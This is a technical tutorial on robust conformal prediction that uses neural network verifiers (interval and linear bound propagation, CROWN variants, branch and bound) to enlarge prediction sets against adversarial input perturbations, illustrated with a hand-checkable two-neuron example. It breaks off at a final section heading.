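# Robust conformal prediction from neural network verification and bound propagation

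## Prediction sets, perturbed inputs and the robust coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for quantifying the uncertainty of a model's predictions. For a classifier, it replaces the single predicted label with a set of labels. For a model that predicts a number, it gives an interval. The user picks an error rate α, and the set or interval contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the model and only a weak one about the data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace the mathematical framework to a 2005 book by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*.

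The assumption about the data fails when someone tampers with the input. Changes too small for a person to notice can greatly alter a neural network's output, and prediction sets built from that output then miss the correct answer far more often than the permitted rate α. Robust conformal prediction enlarges the sets enough to restore the stated probability. One can calculate the enlargement needed with a neural network verifier, an algorithm that computes bounds on the network's output for all inputs within a given distance of a starting point.

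### Split conformal prediction

Most applications use split conformal prediction, which Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues first described in 2002. The user trains the model on one part of the labelled data and holds out another part, the calibration data, to measure how wrong the model tends to be on examples it was not trained on.

That measurement needs a nonconformity score: a number S(x, y) that is large when label y fits input x badly according to the model. For classification a common choice is

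S(x, y) = 1 − f(x)_y

where f(x)_y is the probability that the classifier assigns to label y. (In a neural network these probabilities usually come from a softmax layer, which converts the raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one.) If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the score is 0.05. If it gives the correct label only 0.20, the score is 0.80.

With n calibration examples, the user computes the score of each example's true label, sorts the n scores from smallest to largest, and takes the one at rank

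k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. This score is the calibration threshold q. For a new input x, the prediction set consists of every label whose score is at most q:

C(x) = { y : S(x, y) ≤ q }

In an invented example with two labels, A and B, nine calibration examples have scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.28, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.80, and the user asks for 80% coverage, so α = 0.2. Then k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the threshold is the eighth score, 0.55. For a test input, the network gives B a probability of 0.690 and A a probability of 0.310, so B's score is 0.310 and A's is 0.690. Only B's score is at or below 0.55, so the prediction set is {B}.

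If the user had asked for 90% coverage instead, k would be 9, the threshold would be 0.80, and the set would be {A, B}. At 95%, the formula gives a rank of 10, but there are only nine scores. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) therefore restricts α to values of at least 1/(n + 1). An equivalent convention adds one infinite score to the list. For smaller α, the threshold is then infinite and the set contains every label, which is valid but useless.

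### Why the sets reach their coverage

The argument assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, so randomly splitting a dataset into calibration and test examples satisfies the assumption. Exchangeability is weaker than independence because exchangeable examples may depend on one another.

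If the calibration examples and the test example are exchangeable, so are their scores, as *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) proves in its opening lemma. The reason is that the trained model is fixed by the time anyone computes a score, and the same function S applies to each example. (Scores on the training data would not do, since a network that has memorised its training examples gets low scores on them and would yield a threshold that is too small.)

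When the nine calibration scores and the score of the test input's true label are sorted together, the test score is equally likely to be in any of the ten positions. It is at or below the eighth-smallest calibration score exactly when it is in one of the first eight positions, which has probability 8/10 if there are no ties. For general n, the same argument gives a probability of at least k/(n + 1). Since k was chosen to make this fraction at least 1 − α, the true label is in the set with probability at least 1 − α. The formula for k includes the "+1" because the test score is one of the ranked numbers.

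The coverage is also not much higher than the user asked for. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives an upper limit of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) for scores without ties. With 500 calibration examples and a 90% target, the coverage lies between 90% and about 90.2%.

The argument did not assume that the model is accurate. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) notes that the result holds for any fixed training set, so the method can calibrate whatever predictor the user already has. A bad model produces larger sets instead. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were pure noise, the sets would be random collections of labels, just large enough to contain the right label at the required rate. Researchers in this field call small average set size "efficiency"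 and compare methods mainly on it.

Marginal coverage, the property just derived, is an average over the random draw of both the calibration data and the test example. It does not guarantee coverage of 1 − α for each kind of input. Suppose 80% of inputs are easy and their sets contain the true label 95% of the time, while the other 20% are hard and their sets contain it only 20% of the time. The overall coverage is 0.76 + 0.04 = 0.80, which satisfies the 80% guarantee. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the score 1 − f(x)_y produces the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often. The guarantee also does not fix the coverage of any particular threshold. An unlucky draw of nine calibration examples can give a threshold whose coverage is far from 1 − α, because the guarantee applies only to the average over many such draws.

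### Perturbation balls

A perturbation is a change δ to the input, so that the model receives x̃ = x + δ instead of the clean input x. To have any hope of a guarantee, one has to limit the size of δ. The usual limit is a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within distance ε of x:

B_ε(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }

The bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the coordinates. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate, so every pixel in an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε can change by up to ε at once.

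The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Adding 0.001 to each number changes the image by 0.001 in ℓ∞, about 0.055 in ℓ2 and about 3.07 in ℓ1. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues, 2024) reports one CIFAR-10 experiment with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001 and another with an ℓ2 radius of 0.03. The ℓ∞ ball contains points well outside the ℓ2 ball, even though its radius is numerically thirty times smaller.

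Norm balls also have a symmetry that robust methods depend on. If x̃ lies within ε of x, then x lies within ε of x̃. The classifier's operator has only x̃, but knows that x is somewhere in the ball of radius ε around it. For perturbations without this symmetry, *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) defines an "inverted ball", the smallest set around the received input that is certain to include the clean one.

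### What a chosen perturbation does to coverage

The ranking argument holds only if the test score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the calibration scores. An attacker who picks δ to raise the true label's score moves it towards the top of the ranking, because the calibration scores were computed on clean inputs and don't change. The scores are then no longer exchangeable, so the 8-in-10 count no longer holds. In the running example, suppose that B is the correct label. As a perturbation lowers B's probability from 0.690, label A joins the set once that probability reaches 0.55. Once it falls below 0.45, B drops out and leaves {A}, a single-label set that looks confident but is wrong.

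Adversarial attacks can reduce coverage far below its target. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) tested ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. They took classifiers trained on clean images and attacked every test image with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases the network's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball. The ℓ2 radius was 0.125 for the two CIFAR collections and 0.25 for ImageNet. With the score 1 − f(x)_y, the prediction sets contained the true label for 27.27% of the CIFAR-10 images, 29.24% of the CIFAR-100 images and 38.02% of the ImageNet images.

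The loss of coverage can be mild at smaller radii. Jeary and colleagues used the same type of attack and measured 87.8% coverage on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 radius of 0.03, and 89.0% on CIFAR-100 with a radius of 0.02, against the same 90% target. The two papers use different networks, so the radius may not explain the whole gap. Both sets of figures also probably overstate the worst-case coverage of ordinary conformal prediction somewhat, because an attack algorithm finds a bad point in the ball and not necessarily the worst one. A stronger attack could lower coverage further, so no amount of testing against attacks can establish a guarantee.

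### Robust coverage

Massena and colleagues state the property that robust methods aim for as follows. Let the calibration examples and the clean test example (X, Y) be exchangeable. A method that produces sets C_ε has robust coverage at radius ε if

P( Y ∈ C_ε(X̃) ) ≥ 1 − α

for every random input X̃ that always lies in B_ε(X). The label Y is that of the clean input, since the perturbation is supposed to be too small to change the right answer.

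The definition requires coverage for every allowed X̃, even one that depends on the clean input, the true label and the network's weights. It therefore includes an attacker who knows everything and tailors the perturbation to each image. It also includes random noise and no perturbation at all, so robust coverage implies ordinary coverage. Jeary and colleagues write the condition as one inequality for each fixed δ of length at most ε. Read literally, this would protect only against a single change applied to all inputs, but their proofs also hold for perturbations tailored to each input.

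Robust coverage is still marginal, meaning that it is an average over randomly drawn clean inputs, so the guarantee does not apply if an attacker can also choose which photographs to submit. It also requires that the calibration data are clean and that ε bounds the size of the attack. Gendler and colleagues warn that their sets may lose their coverage if the attack is larger than ε.

A set that always contains every label trivially satisfies the definition, so the difficulty is satisfying it with sets small enough to be useful.

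### Enlarging the set to compensate

If one can prove that no perturbation within the ball raises any label's score by more than M, then raising the threshold from q to q + M is enough to preserve the coverage guarantee on perturbed inputs. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) gives the argument. If the true label belongs to the ordinary set for the clean input, its clean score is at most q. Its score on the perturbed input is then at most q + M, so it belongs to the enlarged set for the perturbed input. The ordinary set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, so the enlarged set does too.

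In the running example, M = 0.10 would raise the threshold to 0.65. Label A has a score of 0.690, so the set would still be {B}. With M = 0.15, the threshold would be 0.70 and the set would become {A, B}. If M is too small, the middle step of the chain can fail, and the guarantee no longer holds. A larger M than necessary preserves the guarantee but enlarges the sets.

A single M has to be large enough for the most sensitive input, which makes the prediction sets for other inputs larger than necessary. A finer version bounds the score separately around each received input. For each label, it computes a lower bound on the label's score over the ball around that input, and includes the label in the set if the bound is at most q. The clean input is somewhere in the ball, so the bound cannot exceed the label's clean score, and the set contains every label that the ordinary set would have contained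 for the clean input. Massena and colleagues regard estimating this lower bound tightly as the central task of robust conformal prediction in general. This is hard when the score comes from a neural network, because finding the exact minimum means minimizing a function with no simple shape over a ball in thousands of dimensions.

The earliest approach, by Gendler and colleagues, replaced the score with its average over random noise added to the input, a technique called randomized smoothing. The averaged score provably changes slowly as the input moves, which gives a bound. Yan and colleagues later fixed a gap in that guarantee, which arises because in practice the average can only be estimated from samples. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) also built on smoothing, partly because smoothing treats the model as a black box and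 so works with any score.

In May 2024, Jeary and colleagues introduced verifiably robust conformal prediction (VRCP), which leaves the score unchanged and uses a verifier to bound the network's outputs over the ball. They describe it as the first work, to their knowledge, to combine neural network verification with conformal prediction to build robust sets.

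## Computing guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs

A neural network verifier takes a trained network f, an input x and a radius ε, and returns a lower limit L_j and an upper limit U_j for each output j. The limits have to hold at every point of the perturbation ball:

L_j ≤ min f_j(x′) and U_j ≥ max f_j(x′), over all x′ in B_ε(x)

A verifier is sound if its limits always satisfy these inequalities, ignoring rounding errors. It is complete if, given enough time, it returns the exact minimum and maximum. Jeary and colleagues' VRCP method requires only soundness.

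Verification papers often define "sound" and "complete" for yes/no questions, such as whether an output stays below 2.3 over the whole ball. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls a verifier sound if its "yes" answers are always correct, and complete if it gives a definite answer given enough time. These definitions are nearly equivalent to the ones for bounds, because one can use a verifier that always answers correctly to find a maximum to any precision, by trying a value, lowering it after a "yes" and raising it after a "no".

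An adversarial attack can't supply such limits, since it may miss the worst point in the ball. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), projected gradient descent with 200 steps and 10 random restarts found no misclassified point in the ball around a handwritten "eight", but an exhaustive search found one that the network classified as a "two".

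### A network small enough to check by hand

In the running example, labels A and B had probabilities 0.310 and 0.690. Suppose they came from this invented network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h1 = relu(x1 + x2)

h2 = relu(x1 − x2)

zA = h1 + h2

zB = h1 − h2 + 1

The function relu(a) = max(0, a) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The logits zA and zB are the network's outputs before the softmax. At the input (1, 0.9), the hidden neurons have values 1.9 and 0.1, the logits are 2.0 and 2.8, and the softmax gives B a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.690.

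Let the perturbation ball have ℓ∞ radius 0.1, so that x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x2 between 0.8 and 1.0. The most useful limits are the highest value of zA and the lowest value of zB, because raising zA or lowering zB favours the wrong label. Both are easy to compute exactly in this example. Where x1 ≥ x2, zA = 2·x1 and zB = 2·x2 + 1, so zA is at most 2.2 and zB is at least 2.6. Where x1 < x2, zA = x1 + x2 and zB = x1 + x2 + 1, so zA stays below 2.0 and zB stays above 2.8. The limits for the whole ball are therefore 2.2 for zA and 2.6 for zB.

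This calculation was short because only one ReLU could switch between zero and positive. In a real network, thousands could switch, and each can double the number of cases.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to avoid the cases is to keep only a lower and an upper limit for every neuron and push them through the network layer by layer. It helps to describe each interval by its centre and its radius (half its width). A linear layer computes W·x + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. If input j can move by at most r_j from its centre, it can move output i by at most |W_ij|·r_j. In the worst case all these contributions push in the same direction, so they add up:

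new centre = W·centre + b

new radius = |W|·radius

Here |W| is the matrix of the weights' absolute values. A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so an interval [l, u] becomes [relu(l), relu(u)]. The same rule works for other increasing activation functions, such as the sigmoid and tanh. Gowal and colleagues point out that the whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

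An ℓ∞ ball is already a box, with radius ε in every coordinate. For other norms, the first layer needs a different formula. Let w be the weights of one first-layer neuron and δ the perturbation, with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε. By Hölder's inequality, w·δ is at most ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some δ in the ball reaches this value. The neuron's input therefore ranges over exactly

w·x + b ± ε‖w‖_q

The norm with index q is the dual of the norm with index p. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, which recovers the |W|·radius rule. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, the largest absolute weight. For the second hidden neuron, with weights (1, −1) and a radius of 0.1, the neuron's input can move by up to 0.2 for an ℓ∞ ball, 0.141 for an ℓ2 ball and 0.1 for an ℓ1 ball. Applying the interval rule to a box around the ℓ2 ball would also be sound, but for a neuron with 3,072 equally large weights (one per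 number in a CIFAR-10 image), it would overstate the movement by a factor of √3072, about 55.

In the example, x1 + x2 has centre 1.9 and radius 0.2, so h1 lies in [1.7, 2.1]. The input to the second neuron has centre 0.1 and radius 0.2, so it lies in [−0.1, 0.3], and after the ReLU, h2 lies in [0, 0.3]. Adding the upper limits of h1 and h2 gives zA ≤ 2.1 + 0.3 = 2.4. For zB, the lowest h1 and the highest h2 give zB ≥ 1.7 − 0.3 + 1 = 2.4.

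Both limits are 0.2 away from the true values. The intervals for h1 and h2 are each exact, but their extremes cannot occur together, because h1 reaches 2.1 only when x2 is 1.0 and h2 reaches 0.3 only when x2 is 0.8. Interval arithmetic does not account for the input that the two neurons share. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates that this loss of precision can occur without any ReLU. If x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], the sum of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 is 2·x1, which lies in [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4].

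Some of the looseness is avoidable in the last layer. Gowal and colleagues bound the difference between two logits by merging the subtraction into the final weight matrix and bounding the result. This is tighter than bounding the logits separately and subtracting, because the shared terms cancel before the bounds are computed.

### Linear bound propagation

Bounding each output by a linear function of the input, instead of by a number, keeps track of shared inputs. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used version called CROWN. It has to approximate the ReLUs but not the linear layers, since a linear function of a linear function is linear.

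Let a be the value going into a ReLU (its pre-activation), and suppose that a lies between l and u over the ball. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always active and h = a. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and h = 0. Neither case needs any approximation. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and CROWN encloses its graph between two straight lines:

α·a ≤ relu(a) ≤ u·(a − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), so its slope is u/(u − l). It lies above the graph between those points because the ReLU is convex. The lower line is αa, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. It never exceeds relu(a) because αa is a weighted average of 0 and a, and relu(a) is at least as large as both. CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

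In the example, the first neuron is always active. The second is unstable, with l = −0.1 and u = 0.3, so the upper slope is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and h2 ≤ 0.75·(x1 − x2) + 0.075. Substituting this into zA gives

zA ≤ (x1 + x2) + 0.75·(x1 − x2) + 0.075 = 1.75·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 0.075

This is a linear function of the input, so the same dual-norm formula gives its maximum over the ball. Its value at the centre is 2.05, and the perturbation can add at most 0.1 × (1.75 + 0.25) = 0.2, so zA ≤ 2.25.

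For the lower limit of zB, h2 enters with a minus sign, so the upper line is again the relevant one:

zB ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.75·(x1 − x2) − 0.075 + 1 = 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 + 0.925

The value at the centre is 2.75, and subtracting 0.2 gives 2.55.

The remaining error of 0.05 comes entirely from the line over the unstable ReLU. The linear function for zA is highest at (1.1, 1.0). There the second neuron's input is 0.1, so h2 is also 0.1, but the line has the value 0.15. At (0.9, 0.8), where the function for zB is lowest, h2 is again 0.1 and the line again has the value 0.15.

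In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output, using a procedure called back-substitution. It writes an output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons and replaces each neuron with one of its two lines. For an upper limit, it uses the upper line for neurons with positive weights and the lower line for those with negative weights. For a lower limit, it reverses the choice. This gives a linear function of the previous layer, and the verifier repeats the step until only the input is left. Drawing the lines requires l and u for every hidden neuron, so the verifier first finds these values layer by layer, starting with the earliest, by treating each hidden neuron as an output of a shorter network.

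Loose bounds on a network's hidden values loosen the linear relaxations built from them. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval arithmetic to compute some of the hidden bounds in a deep test network, the bounds on its outputs changed by more than 700.

Linear bounds aren't always tighter than interval bounds. In the example, the lower line for h2 with α = 1 falls to −0.1, while interval propagation gives the correct lower limit of 0. A verifier can compute both bounds and keep the tighter one, since the true value satisfies both.

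Zhang and colleagues measured the largest radius within which CROWN could prove that an image's predicted class would not change to a randomly chosen wrong one. They compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the upper and lower bounding lines the same slope. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN's average ℓ∞ radius was 0.00169, 26% larger than Fast-Lin's 0.00134, because CROWN can choose the slope of the lower line. CROWN took 16.66 seconds per image on a single processor thread, compared with 8.98 seconds for Fast-Lin.

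CROWN originally covered plain feed-forward networks. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and Zhang, 2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, a software library that applies linear bound propagation to general network structures, including residual networks and transformers. Jeary and colleagues use this library in VRCP.

### Optimizing the slopes: α-CROWN

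CROWN's rule for the lower slope looks at one neuron at a time. The slope with the smallest area at each neuron need not give the best limit at the output, but every choice between 0 and 1 is sound, so a verifier is free to search for a better one. Xu and colleagues do this in *Fast and Complete*, and their method is now known as α-CROWN. It gives each unstable neuron its own α, computes how the final limit changes with each α, and adjusts them all by gradient steps, moving any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. For a lower limit the search maximizes over the slopes, and for an upper limit it minimizes. (The formula printed in the paper has these the other way round, apparently by mistake, which would pick the loosest slopes.)

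The search can safely stop early because the limit is valid at every step. The hidden neurons' limits also depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so the same search can tighten them. α-CROWN can therefore find tighter output limits than a linear programming solver, which finds the best output limit for fixed hidden limits but can't improve those hidden limits as it runs. Xu and colleagues report that α-CROWN is also one or two orders of magnitude faster than such solvers.

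In the example, the lower limit of zA depends on the slope α of the lower line for h2 and equals 1.7 + 0.1·α. Fast-Lin's slope of 0.75 gives 1.775. Optimization would raise α to 1, which gives the exact limit of 1.8, though CROWN's rule happens to choose α = 1 here already. The upper limit of zA and the lower limit of zB use only the upper line, which has no free slope, so α-CROWN leaves them at 2.25 and 2.55 and cannot close the gap to their exact values.

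In the original paper, *Fast and Complete*, α-CROWN computes bounds by optimizing slopes, and branch and bound is a separate procedure that calls it many times. Vorobyov and Ilyushin likewise describe α-CROWN as tightening the bounds "without any branching". Jeary and colleagues instead describe it as employing "a branch-and-bound algorithm to tighten the CROWN bounds", an understandable mistake because *Fast and Complete* presents both procedures together. They also classify α-CROWN as incomplete, which is correct for slope optimization alone, so this is most likely what they ran on their CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. They used plain CROWN for their larger TinyImageNet model. The mistake doesn't affect their coverage guarantee, which holds for any sound bounds.

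### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits the problem into smaller ones and computes output bounds for each. The upper bound for the whole ball is the largest of the parts' upper bounds, and the lower bound is the smallest of their lower bounds. If these bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the worst part again.

The usual way to split is to pick an unstable neuron and treat its active and inactive states separately, so that neither part needs an approximation for that neuron. In the example one split of h2 is enough:

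- If h2 is active, zA = 2·x1 and zB = 2·x2 + 1, so zA ≤ 2.2 and zB ≥ 2.6.
- If h2 is inactive, zA = x1 + x2 and zB = x1 + x2 + 1, so zA ≤ 2.1 and zB ≥ 2.7.

Combining the two gives 2.2 and 2.6, the exact answers.

One can also split the input region. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes this for control problems, where the network has few inputs. In the example, halving the range of x1 gives the exact upper limit for zA but not for zB, where it gives 2.567. Halving the range of x2 instead gives 2.233 for zA and 2.6 for zB. The limits therefore depend on which input is split, and software uses rules of thumb to choose it. Input splitting is generally infeasible for images, because halving each of 3,072 coordinates once would produce 2^3072 parts.

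Plain linear bound propagation ignores the condition that a neuron split places on the input. In the inactive case above, the limit of 2.1 for zA came from the whole ball, including points where h2 is active. Under the condition x1 ≤ x2, zA cannot exceed 2.0. The omission was harmless in the example, but Xu and colleagues prove that it can make branch and bound incomplete. After many splits, the chosen states may contradict each other, so that no input satisfies them all. Linear bound propagation still returns limits for that empty region, and if these are too loose, no neurons are left to split. Xu and colleagues restore completeness by passing such cases to a linear programming solver, which detects the contradiction.

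Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, instead build the split conditions into the bound itself. In the inactive case, x1 − x2 is at most zero, so for any β ≥ 0

zA = x1 + x2 ≤ x1 + x2 − β·(x1 − x2)

With β = 0, the right-hand side reaches 2.1 over the ball. With β = 1, it equals 2·x2, which is at most 2.0, the exact limit. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so a verifier can optimize β and the slopes together by gradient steps. Wang and colleagues report speeds up to three orders of magnitude higher than branch and bound with linear programming.

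Bounds that are fast to compute can be more useful than tighter ones. Xu and colleagues compared their method with BaBSR, an older verifier based on linear programming, on CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of one hour per problem. On the easy problems for their base network, their method needed more branches on average (2,589 against 585) but took less time (12 seconds against 523). On a deeper network, it failed to finish 1.6% of the problems, compared with 54.0% for BaBSR. Although a complete verifier can settle every problem given enough time, their method left 13.0% of the hard problems for the base network unfinished after an hour, with nearly 97,000 branches on average.

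The α,β-CROWN verifier combines slope optimization, the β terms and branch and bound on graphics processors. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, it won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition every year from 2021 to 2024. It won again in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organizers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, so a fast but unsound tool would do badly. The 2025 version of α,β-CROWN added a procedure that discards parts of the search region already known to be safe. Its developers say this cut the problem size and running time by more than half for some control problems.

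### Exact solvers and worst-case hardness

Earlier complete verifiers either gave the whole problem to a general-purpose solver or extended one. *Reluplex* (2017), by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can hold together. To prove that zA never exceeds 2.3, for instance, the solver searches for an input in the ball with zA > 2.3. If no such input exists, the property holds.

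*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex temporarily allows the input and output of a ReLU to be inconsistent, then repairs the inconsistencies. It splits a neuron into its two states only when repairs are not enough. Katz and colleagues tested it on networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They could verify networks ten times larger than earlier techniques could handle, but these were still small. Zhang and colleagues say that Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest successful perturbation for a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons.

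Mixed-integer programming is an alternative. A mixed-integer program optimizes a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets a variable d that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ a − l·(1 − d)

With d = 1 these constraints force h = a, and with d = 0 they force h = 0, so the encoding is exact. Letting d take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, which is much easier to solve. Eliminating d then gives h ≤ u·(a − l)/(u − l), the same upper line that CROWN uses. In the example, the linear program therefore also returns 2.25 for zA, and restricting d to 0 or 1 lowers this to 2.2.

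Gowal and colleagues evaluated their trained networks with a commercial mixed-integer solver, limited to 10 minutes per test image. When the solver ran out of time, they used the linear program instead, and if that was also inconclusive, they counted the image as vulnerable. Their reported error rates are therefore upper bounds on the true rates.

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete by converting 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a verification problem. So unless P = NP, no complete method can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size. With k unstable neurons there are up to 2^k combinations of states, or about 10^15 for k = 50. Most problems require checking far fewer, because tight bounds settle large groups of combinations at once.

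### What the limits cost

The table gives the limits for the example and the approximate cost for a fully connected network with m layers of n neurons each.

| Method | Upper limit of zA | Lower limit of zB | Order of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 2.4 | 2.4 | m·n² |
| CROWN | 2.25 | 2.55 | m²·n³ |
| α-CROWN | 2.25 | 2.55 | m²·n³ per gradient step |
| Branch and bound | 2.2 | 2.6 | cost of one set of limits × number of parts, up to 2^k |

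The figure for CROWN is from Zhang and colleagues. Back-substitution from one layer multiplies n × n matrices through up to m layers, which takes about m·n³ operations, and the verifier repeats this for every layer to bound the hidden neurons. Interval propagation only multiplies matrices by vectors. CROWN therefore takes about m·n times as many operations, or roughly 7,000 times as many for the seven-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, although graphics processors do much of the extra work in parallel.

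Memory is often a tighter constraint than time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. The first weight matrix alone takes about 4 gigabytes, and the run needed about 27 gigabytes for a batch of 2,048 inputs. Splitting the matrices between two processors halved the memory each one needed. In deeper networks, splitting also loosened the bounds, because their implementation then used intervals for some of the hidden neurons. They also tried storing the weights in pieces and assembling each layer only when needed. This saved less memory (34–39% at the peak) but left the bounds unchanged.

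## From output bounds to bounds on the score

Most verifiers bound only the logits. This is enough to decide whether a perturbation can change the predicted class, because the softmax preserves the order of the logits. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) adds the practical reason that a linear optimization model cannot directly contain a whole network with a softmax. But the score 1 − f(x)_y depends on the value of the probability f(x)_y, so robust conformal prediction has to convert bounds on the logits into bounds on that probability.

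Jeary and colleagues define the best-case score as one minus the verifier's upper bound on the label's probability, and the worst-case score as one minus the lower bound. They do not explain how they get from logits to probabilities. Several methods are sound, but some give much tighter bounds than others.

### Corner bounds

One can write the softmax so that it depends only on differences between logits:

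f(x)_y = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(z_j − z_y)), summing over all labels j other than y

Raising z_y makes every term of the sum smaller, so the probability rises. Raising any other logit makes one term larger, so the probability falls. Suppose the verifier has shown that each logit z_j lies between L_j and U_j. These limits form a box, and the probability of y is highest at the corner where z_y is at its upper limit and all the other logits are at their lower limits. It is lowest at the opposite corner. This gives

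best-case score = 1 − 1 / (1 + Σ e^(L_j − U_y))

worst-case score = 1 − 1 / (1 + Σ e^(U_j − L_y))

Each label has its own pair of corners, but one run of the verifier usually supplies all the limits. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) give the same bounds in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*. They note that the upper bound on the probability matches one that Julian Bitterwolf and colleagues used in 2020 to limit a network's confidence on inputs unlike its training data.

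In the two-neuron network, label A has an actual score of 0.690. Its best-case score uses the highest zA and the lowest zB:

| Limits | zA at most | zB at least | Best-case score of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.599 |
| Linear bound propagation | 2.25 | 2.55 | 0.574 |
| Interval bound propagation | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.500 |

With exact or linear limits, A's best-case score is above the calibration threshold of 0.55, so A stays out of the prediction set. With interval limits, the score falls below the threshold, so A enters the set even though no input in the ball gives it a score that low. B's worst-case score is computed at the same corner. With two labels, it equals one minus A's best-case score, so it is 0.401 with exact limits.

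### Bounding the differences between logits

The corner formulas treat every combination of logits in the box as possible. But the logits all depend on the same input, so they may not be able to reach their limits together.

Bounding zA and zB separately gives a loose upper bound on the score of A. The exact lower limit of zA is 1.8 and the exact upper limit of zB is 3.0, which together give a score of 0.769. No input reaches both limits, because zA is 1.8 only when x1 = 0.9 and zB is 3.0 only when x1 is at least 1.0. The highest score that any input in the ball produces is 0.731. A complete verifier would not help here, since both limits are already exact.

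The remedy is to bound the differences z_j − z_y directly, because the softmax depends only on them. Wei and colleagues point out that L_j − U_y is always a valid lower bound on such a difference but may not be the tightest. Gowal and colleagues merge the subtraction into the last layer, which can give a tighter bound.

In the example, merging the last layer gives

zA − zB = (h1 + h2) − (h1 − h2 + 1) = 2·h2 − 1

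The first hidden neuron cancels in the difference between the logits. Interval bound propagation already bounds h2 between 0 and 0.3, so the difference lies between −1 and −0.4, and both limits are exact. The best-case score of A is now 0.599 and its worst-case score is 0.731. Interval bound propagation, which needs the least computation, therefore gives tighter bounds here than linear bound propagation did on separate logits. Deeper networks would gain less, because merging the last layer cannot tighten loose bounds from earlier layers.

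Bounding pairwise differences means bounding more outputs. With K labels there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for CIFAR-10, 4,950 for CIFAR-100 and 19,900 for the 200 classes of TinyImageNet. The worst-case score of a calibration example needs only the K − 1 differences that involve its true label.

### Passing the softmax to the verifier

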